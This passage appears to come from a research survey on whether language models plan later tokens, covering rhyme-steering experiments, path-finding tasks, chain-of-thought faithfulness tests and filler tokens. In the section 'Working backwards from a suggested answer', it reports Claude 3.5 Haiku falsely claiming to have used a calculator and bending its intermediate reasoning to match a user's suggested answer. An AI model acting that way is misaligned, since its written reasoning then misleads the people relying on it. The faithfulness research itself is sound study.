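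They then applied the split to a transformer trained on Othello moves. A disc counted as useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal next moves. They trained the model and fitted probes for the board. They then repeated the training exactly and estimated at every step how much each part of the gradient had moved the hidden states towards the final board representation. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals for the totals:

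| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Squares that don't affect the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Squares that don't affect the next move get no clear direct contribution, which explains why the model represents them less accurately. The other two parts explain why it still represents them to some extent. The shared part seems to be larger than the pre-cached one, so the model may represent much of the board because it needs the same calculation at other positions. The sizes of these contributions are less certain than the general pattern, because the intervals are wide and the estimates come from one training run and only the 16 central squares.

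### Preparing for later tokens without predicting them

Repeating a training run is too expensive for large models, so Rofin and colleagues used a different measure on the finished Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the KL divergence. The ratio

Q = (total change in predictions of later tokens) / (change in the prediction of the next token)

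is high for features that mainly affect later text. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely than others to have very high or very low values of Q.

Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The maps relied less on features with a high Q than on features with a low Q. If pre-caching made later tokens decodable, high-Q features should have been especially useful for decoding them. Rofin and colleagues therefore call the result strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that the ability to decode later tokens doesn't come from implicit planning.

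The first part of that conclusion is reasonable, at least for information that a linear map can read, but the second part doesn't follow. Suppose a model forms a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" in the bookkeeper example. The representation helps immediately by making "an" more likely, so the direct part of the gradient can produce it, and even a myopic model could learn it. By Wu's definition it would be a breadcrumb, but it would also represent a word that the model hasn't written yet and influence the word before it.

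Pre-caching, on the other hand, doesn't require the model to represent any later token. In the synthetic task, the model computes the sines for later use, but they don't indicate which output will come next or whether the sum will be needed. Experiments on pre-caching therefore can't show whether models plan words in advance. Testing that requires changing the representation of a particular later word and observing what the model writes.

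### When training never teaches the lookahead

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, the model has to write out the only path from the start to the goal. Suppose the start is 5, the goal is 40, and the paths are 5–8–19–40, 5–12–3–31 and 5–27–16–22. The prompt lists the connections in random order. To write "8" first, the model has to find where each path ends or trace the path back from 40. Once "8" is in the prefix, the model only has to look up the connection from 8 to 19.

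Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the lookup, predicting the later nodes produces almost no gradient that could train it to trace the path in advance. In the sine task, by contrast, the later output stays hard to predict unless the model has prepared for it, so the future terms of the gradient remain strong.

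Only the first node still provides a training signal for learning to search, and that signal is weak. Tracing the path takes several operations in a row, and one wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node. If there are ten candidate operations at each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations may predict the first node better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of steps.

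The models they tested behaved as this account predicts. They fitted their 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five when there are five paths. When given a random first node, they followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that during generation the model probably gets the first node wrong, which leads to further errors.

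Models learned the task when they were trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start, because each node then follows from the one before. The transformers could therefore learn the backward search, but they didn't learn it from next-token training in the usual order.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that stories have the same problem. A writer may need to choose a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but a model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory in the prefix. However, real stories contain many hints of what is to come, so training on them may encourage a model to look ahead more than training on the graph task does.

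### Predicting several tokens at once

Training can remove the shortcut by making the model predict later tokens without access to the earlier ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the path in the model's input with copies of a meaningless token and trained the model to output the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases, the models couldn't fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, they also succeeded on new examples and learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if they worked backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that the method didn't work consistently. Rofin and colleagues mention that *Looking beyond the next token* instead reorders the tokens in the input.

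A more common form of multi-token prediction keeps the real text in the input but adds extra outputs at each position. With K outputs, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ Σₖ log Pₖ(xᵢ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xᵢ), for k = 1 to K

In the bookkeeper example, the first output at "is" predicts the article, and the second predicts the noun before the article is known. The second output should give "bookkeeper" a probability of 0.50 and "accountant" 0.24. Information about the noun directly lowers a loss at "is", so training can favor it even if no later position uses it. The extra outputs are usually dropped during generation, and the model still generates text one token at a time.

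Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared this method with normal training on their path-finding tasks:

| Task | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of four nodes | 92% correct | 88% correct |
| Paths of six nodes | 60% correct | 85% correct |

The improvement on longer paths is large. If the decoy begins at the start node like the two correct paths, a model that picked one of the three paths at random and followed it would be right about 67% of the time, so the 60% accuracy with next-token training doesn't require lookahead. On the invented grammar, multi-token training only slightly slowed the decline in mutual information over the first ten tokens. The group found no consistent difference between next-token and multi-token training across its experiments.

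## Do models choose a later word before writing up to it?

Most researchers who test whether a model picks a word in advance use rhyming couplets. The rhyme word comes at the end of the second line, so the researchers know which position to look at. The model also writes several words before the rhyme that could lead up to it.

### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". With greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without a planned ending and then choosing a last word that rhymed with "grab it" and fit the topic of carrots.

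In the attribution graph for "rabbit", features on the token "it" activated features for its rhyme sound, which activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidates' features were active at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. From there they fed into features at the end of the second line that promote the output "rabbit".

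To test the graph, the group suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the original model and added a "green" feature from another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the last word only when they made it at the newline.

The words leading up to the planned ending also depended on it. In the attribution graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison.

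They also added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal and not just the word.

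This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks an ending first, since general disruption would be unlikely to produce a sensible line with the chosen ending, or to have an effect at only one token. It is less clear how often the model does this. The group found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned.

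### Planning "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two conditions. In forward planning, the model internally represents a word at least two tokens ahead, and that representation causes it to write the word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model could represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas" and later write "Austin" because of that representation. This would be forward planning only, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

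The choice between "a" and "an" can meet both conditions with a single word in between. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All the models were good at predicting "a". When the noun needed "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

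In that model, features for "accountant" were active at "is". They fed into features that promote the word itself, and then into features that promote "an". When the researchers set the planning features to zero in examples a model had got right, "an" became less probable. When they multiplied the features by five in examples it had got wrong, "an" became much more probable. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. The models tend to write "a" by default, so planning the noun seems to matter mainly for overriding that default.

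The "accountant" vector might raise the score of "an" just because it resembles the unembedding vector for "an". To check this, the researchers amplified the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and the amplification now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, probably the ones for writing "a" or "an".

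The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it wouldn't need to plan. A second task makes this less likely. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is 1", which isn't a fixed phrase. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is". Some wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. The larger models chose the verb correctly, and their circuits also contained features for the number.

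This partly answers the question from the bookkeeper example. Qwen-3 14B often represents the noun before it writes "an", and that representation affects its choice of article. But it may well choose "a" without using the noun.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

The same models did much less planning in verse. Hanna and Ameisen had them continue 985 opening lines. Qwen-3 14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

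After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its circuit shows little planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through that line, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the "-ayed" sound were active. Attention then carried information about that sound into the second line, where it stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

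To test for forward planning, the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if vowel matches are included. The change came many tokens before the rhyme word, so the result meets the first condition.

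To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model fill it in. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily when completing them, but it did equally well with both kinds of line. When the model completed steered lines without steering, it still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed some of the words before the last one, but they didn't clearly lead to the new rhyme.

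In a small minority of couplets, the larger models seemed to plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active just before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while a model continued simple children's stories, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word they had chosen, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but the results depended on how much the researchers strengthened the features.

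### Where the rhyme information is

The Qwen circuit gets the rhyme from the end of the first line, while Claude 3.5 Haiku already represents candidate words at the newline. Ma and Rui looked for this difference in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the information at the newline seems to be specific to verse.

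They then patched the hidden states at one token between pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". Both prompts continued with "and hoped that". If the model completed the "fright" prompt with "someone would appear", it had switched to the other rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the states at all layers at once:

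| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme information at the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed at which depth the information reached that token. Patches at the line's last word switched the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Patches at the newline began to work at about the same depth and switched the rhyme 63% of the time at layer 33. The information therefore moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30.

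Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the newline. In a stricter version of the head-patching test described earlier, the researchers changed only what these heads pass between those two positions. This switched the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% rate from replacing the whole state. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. But steering with much more data showed the same contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

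### Steering at the end of the first line

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more positive verdict on planning in open models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using ten rhyme families such as "-ing" and "-ight". To steer from one family to another, they averaged the hidden states at one position over lines from each family and added the difference:

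x′ = x + 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

Researchers steered the models towards a new rhyme at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. In most models, steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

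To measure backward planning, the group removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing last word. For example, "trick" is a reasonable guess after "And stood for years, enduring every", even without knowing that the first line ended in "brick". All the models chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. They did about as well at recovering the new rhyme from steered lines, so steering had produced lines that led up to the new rhyme.

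The group also tested answers to questions, using pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale". At the end of the question, they steered the model from one noun towards the other and checked whether it wrote "a" or "an". In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common. The noun itself changed less reliably. When a question strongly suggested one answer, the models wrote the noun they were steered towards much less often than when the question asked for that noun.

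The researchers asked Gemma3 27B a harder question, about how many keys are left when four out of seven are lost. In one case, steering towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of runs and then "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone doesn't explain the wrong number. At least some of the time, the steering vector therefore carried the number as well as the verb form.

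Steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with that of Ma and Rui, who used a different method and different poems.

### Two tests of a two-billion-parameter model

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the Claude steering test on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt ended just before the rhyme word, with "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" sound and added one for "around". Doing this at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" in Gemma from about 5 in 100 million to 45.7%. Doing it at any other token had almost no effect.

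The first version of the paper called this position the planning site and presented the result as a replication. In a correction from July 2026, Jacopin notes that this position differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that steering at the newline has no effect on the rhyme in these models. The strong effect at this position therefore doesn't show that the model plans, because a feature that promotes "around" will have most effect right before the model chooses a word, whether or not it plans.

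Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, then ended the prompt at the newline, so the models had the whole last line to plan and write. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at that newline made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's ending didn't change to rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, a word added at the newline usually appeared at the end of the line.

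Jacopin might have missed the relevant features by looking for ones that promote a given word, since a feature that represents a word for later use might look different. A further test on Gemma therefore used no features and instead replaced the whole state at the newline, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word that set the rhyme. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two newline states did differ, so the newline held information about the rhyme word, but the model made little or no use of it for the ending. The experiment would have detected switching if it had occurred in at least about 1.4% of lines.

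In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that promote a later token. A feature passed their test if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later token from the text. No features for "habit" passed. The features that promoted it affected the output only at the last step, where cues from the sound of "grab it" and the compulsion in "had to" combined. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this improvisation in Claude.

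The model did pass the test on some short programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues classed 13 of 60 tasks it solved as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and left out the instruction to sort by element 1.

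This evidence for planning is weaker than the classification suggests. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place left for the "1", so the "1" may be missing because the token changed rather than because the model lost a plan. The counting model had the same problem, and the same check would help here, which is to keep the comma in the text and see whether the "1" still disappears.

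In another case, a model had to write a program to find the nth tetrahedral number. The researchers traced what they described as a plan for the "2" in the formula to a feature at the word "find" in the instruction. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but the feature can't have been such a plan. The causal mask prevents the state at "find" from depending on the later words that specify what to find, so the feature can't have represented a number that the formula would need.

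### Does the model just look back at the rhyme word?

A model can rhyme without choosing a word in advance by attending to the first line when it generates the rhyming word. If the first line ends in "fright", a state that represents "-ight" describes text already in the prefix, much as a board representation in Othello describes the moves so far. Changing that state has nearly the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme will respond to it, whether or not it plans. Steering the rhyme at the last word of the first line is therefore weak evidence for planning on its own.

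The results for most open models fit this account. Patching at the last word switches the rhyme but patching at the newline doesn't, and the Qwen circuit includes the step of looking back. In Gemma 2 2B, the state at the newline reflects the rhyme word but has little effect on the rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked, but it still could when only one was, although the words leading up to the rhyme were somewhat less fitting. The model evidently has two sources for the rhyme. But the newline could simply hold a copy of the sound, in which case the model would still be retrieving the sound from an earlier token.

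Evidence about particular words is more informative, because many words share a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending between "night" and "light", which rhyme. Steering at the newline changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, and it worked less well than steering between rhyme families. The test used a single prompt, but it suggests that by the end of the first line, Gemma3 27B represents something more specific than a sound.

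Looking back for a rhyme can't alone explain the results in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", yet suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as the end. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the model can't have got it from the first line. The model probably also gets the rhyme directly from the first line, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this, since they moved only the features for whole words from token to token.

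A model can also combine looking back with planning. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline throughout the second line. These heads affect the output at only a few positions, usually near the end of the line. In one couplet, they helped the steered model write "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". To prefer "sun", the model has to take the rhyme into account three words before the end. A model can begin a line without having chosen an ending, look back halfway through, and then prepare the last few words. This would count as backward planning over a short distance, and it fits both the Qwen circuit and the phrases such as "in the night".

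### Why the verdicts differ

The studies changed different things in different models, and they didn't require the same evidence from the words before the rhyme:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Test of the words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for whole words | They fit the new ending |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Features for rhyme sounds | They make the new rhyme easier for a steered model |
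| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | Average difference between rhyme families | They lead to the new rhyme without the first line |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | The whole hidden state at one token | None |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for later tokens | At least one changes |
| Jacopin | Four models, up to 2.6B | Features for rhymes, or the whole state | None |

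Maar's group and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen3, and much of their disagreement about it comes from the definition of backward planning. Maar's group removed the first line before completing the second, so even a slight tendency towards the new rhyme could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and, in their main comparison, the steering as well. Both strongly influence the last word, so a small hint in the second line may make no visible difference, and the same line could pass one test and fail the other. The two groups agree that the rhyme affects some words before the last one, but disagree about whether the effect is large enough to call backward planning. Neither test shows that the model had chosen a word before it started the line.

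The position where a method is applied also matters. In the prolepsis paper, Jacopin reported that six methods without transcoders failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, including one that added average differences between rhyme groups. Maar and colleagues succeeded with a very similar method, but they applied it at the end of the first line, while Jacopin applied it just before the rhyme word. A method's failure at one position is therefore poor evidence that it can't work at another.

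Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, which may have weakened their steering. Jacopin's patch replaces the whole state at a token, so it includes every feature there, but it shows only whether that state matters, not which word or sound it contains.

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the models. Within a family, larger models generally show more signs of planning. But Gemma2 9B uses the newline, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't, so size can't be the only cause. Ma and Rui don't know why Gemma-3-27B differs.

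Training after pretraining may contribute to planning. In Maar's experiments, instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes had features for a wrong token as well as the right one, and in one case suppressing the features for the wrong token led it to the correct formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it, but this depends on their doubtful classification of tasks as planning or improvisation.

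Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but haven't tested, that reinforcement learning could have a larger effect. A model that trains on its own text has to find a noun that fits even when it has chosen a bad article. This doesn't happen with teacher forcing, because the article comes from the training text.

These open-model studies don't cover the largest current systems. The largest model in them, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024, as does Claude 3.5 Haiku. Transcoders for much bigger models are scarce, but activation patching works without them. Researchers can run the newline test on any model whose weights they have and can fit on their hardware.

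## Do written reasoning steps determine the answer?

The couplet experiments tested whether a model represents a word before writing it. A model that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, may likewise represent its answer before writing the steps that lead up to it, or it may need those steps to compute the answer.

### Extra depth from written tokens

Since results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as a written token, a computation with too many consecutive steps for one pass has to go through the text. Suppose a prompt lists swaps of three objects, and the model writes the new order after each one:

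| Instruction | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Starting order | A B C |
| Swap the first and second | B A C |
| Swap the second and third | B C A |
| Swap the first and second | C B A |

When a model writes the result of each swap on a new line, it needs only the previous line and the next swap instruction, and attention can retrieve both. The model can therefore work through a thousand swaps by writing a thousand lines, without needing extra layers.

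*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) measures the difference written steps make by comparing transformers with circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each number can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. Such circuits can't compute whether a long list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They therefore can't track which of two cups hides a ball through a long list of "swap" and "stay" instructions, because the ball ends up where it started only if the number of swaps is even.

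A transformer of this kind that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, provided that its hidden states grow slightly with input length. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining many rearrangements or squaring a number repeatedly, with the largest gains in models with few layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a model gains little from written reasoning steps if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the length. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000.

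These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't predict where a particular model will fail. With the doubling method that some models learned for tracking shuffles, 20 layers could in principle cover about a million shuffles in a single pass. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist. Training may not find those parameters, and a model that writes out steps may not use the steps to reach its answer.

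### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. Written reasoning improved accuracy on seven of their eight tasks. To test how much the answers depended on the reasoning, they cut each piece of reasoning off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model answer from each shortened version. If further sentences no longer change the answer, the model presumably wrote them when the conclusion was already settled, which Lanham and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning.

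*LIFT* (2025) uses a version of this test that also picks up partial changes. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score of step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

A reasoning step's score is how much the answer's log-probability drops when that step and everything after it are missing. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 after the full reasoning and 0.30 after the first two steps, the third step scores ln(0.90 / 0.30), or about 1.10. If the probability is already 0.85 after two steps, the third step scores only about 0.06.

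A low score near the end is unsurprising because a model that has written "B C A" in the swap example can probably do the last swap without writing it down, even if it needed all the earlier lines. A low score for the first step is more informative because the model must be able to get the answer from the question alone. But it might still use the written steps when they are there. Similarly, GPT-2 small normally used its name-mover heads but had a backup that let it almost do without them.

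Other tests put an error into the reasoning. Suppose a researcher changes "B C A" in the table to "A C B". If the model then writes "C A B", it has used the altered line. If it writes "C B A", it has gone back to the instructions. A changed answer shows that the model used the altered text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the error or noticed and repaired it. This ambiguity is a particular problem with reasoning models, which often recheck their work. Tampering can also disrupt these models in other ways, and it sometimes made DeepSeek-R1 stop reasoning altogether.

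*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used both kinds of test to compare ways of writing out reasoning. By both measures, answers depended most on the text when the model split a question into smaller ones and answered each in a separate context. A model that sees only one of the smaller questions can't tailor its reply to an answer it already has for the original question. Among the tasks tested, cutting the reasoning short changed answers least on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, presumably because a model can often answer those from memory.

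Lanham and colleagues add that post-hoc reasoning can still correctly describe how a model reached its answer. The truncation test measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning is accurate.

### Sentences that redirect the answer

Reasoning models write much longer texts, and truncation alone doesn't show which sentences set the direction of the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined truncation with resampling, much as the forking-token studies did for single tokens. It tested two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, both trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The study had the models rewrite the text from a given sentence onwards many times, then compared the final answers with those reached when the sentence was kept.

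A rewritten sentence often means the same as the original, so the comparison should count only rewrites that differ in meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives the formula as

importance(S) = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

For an invented example, suppose a model writes "Let me convert this to binary first". From there, 90% of its answers are 20 and 10% are 19. When it writes something different at that point, 40% are 20 and 60% are 19. The importance of the sentence is

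0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) = 0.75

If the alternatives had led to 88% and 12%, it would be only 0.002.

In both models, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty were more important on average than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. The share of correct answers also rose or fell sharply at some sentences where the reasoning changed direction. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that high-level sentences organise the reasoning, and they call the most influential sentences "thought anchors".

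A calculation can get a low score even when the answer depends on its result. If the next step is to multiply 17 by 24, a model will probably write 408 each time it regenerates the sentence. If it writes something else first, it can still do the multiplication a little later.

*Thought Branches* reports that reasoning models often bring a removed idea back later, so a sentence can look unimportant because its replacement soon leads to the same idea. The researchers count how many times they have to intervene to keep the idea out, and call this count its resilience. They also compute a stricter importance score using only texts in which the idea never appears. An idea that keeps coming back probably follows from the question or from earlier steps, so removing one sentence that states it leaves most of what leads the model to that idea in place.

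### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Resampling shows which sentences matter but not how the model produced them. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote intermediate steps in three calculations.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64 and using the result to write its answer, so the written step matched the calculation inside the network.

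Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one, and gave a number. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They note that their method could have missed one, and that the model may have used some statistical knowledge to guess. For instance, the cosine of a random large number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1, which makes some first digits better guesses than others.

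In the third case, the problem again required this cosine, which the model then had to multiply by 5. The user claimed to have calculated an answer of 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755.) In the graph, features for the suggested "4" combined with features for "5" and for dividing by 5 to promote 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate result that would produce it.

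The researchers tested this by suppressing groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5, the model's output shifted away from 0.8. They also varied the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the number the user gave. On the square-root problem, the model always computed 8 as the root of 64 and answered correctly, despite some second-guessing.

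Changing the hint is the more convincing test because it doesn't put the network into an artificial state. Still, the examples were somewhat artificial, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to the hint, since they hold attention weights fixed.

The backward-worked case shows a limit of corruption tests. Once "0.8" is in the prefix, multiplying by 5 gives 4, and if a researcher changed it to 0.6, the model might well answer 3. The answer would then depend on the written step even though the model had derived that step from the answer. This resembles backward planning, but the prompt supplied the answer, as a couplet's first line supplies the rhyme sound, so the model didn't choose it in advance.

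### Filler tokens

Extra tokens can help a model even if their content is irrelevant. For example, a prompt might contain a problem, then the numbers from 1 to 100, and then a request for an immediate answer. The network can work on the problem at each number's position and then use the results when it writes the answer. If the numbers came before the problem, the causal mask would prevent this.

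Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't add depth. They are the same whatever the network computes, so they can't carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom. In the swap example, the model can start the next step from a written "B C A" but not from a "7" in the same place. Filler should help most with problems that split into parts the model can work on in parallel.

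*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can do as well with filler tokens as with written reasoning on certain tasks. Filler tokens didn't help the commercial models of the time on common question-answering and mathematics tests, where Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with them as when they answered directly.

Later models benefit from filler text or repeats of the problem before the answer. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and had them answer without reasoning first. Adding a count to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots raised it to 50% and meaningless Latin text to 51%, so the content of the filler made little difference. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51%. The oldest model to show a measurable gain from filler or repetition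 was Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024.

The gains were often larger on generated arithmetic with five to seven operations per problem:

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
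| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The small changes for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 could easily be chance, and so could the effect of counting on GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with counting, but repeating the problem helped it a lot. More filler isn't always better, since Opus 4.5's score fell back to 55.5% when the count went up to 1,000.

A higher score alone doesn't prove that the model computes anything at the filler positions, because a changed prompt can affect a model for many reasons. For example, the instructions might make it treat the problem more carefully. That seems unlikely for Opus 4.5, since its gain on the competition problems was almost as large without the sentence that explained the filler.

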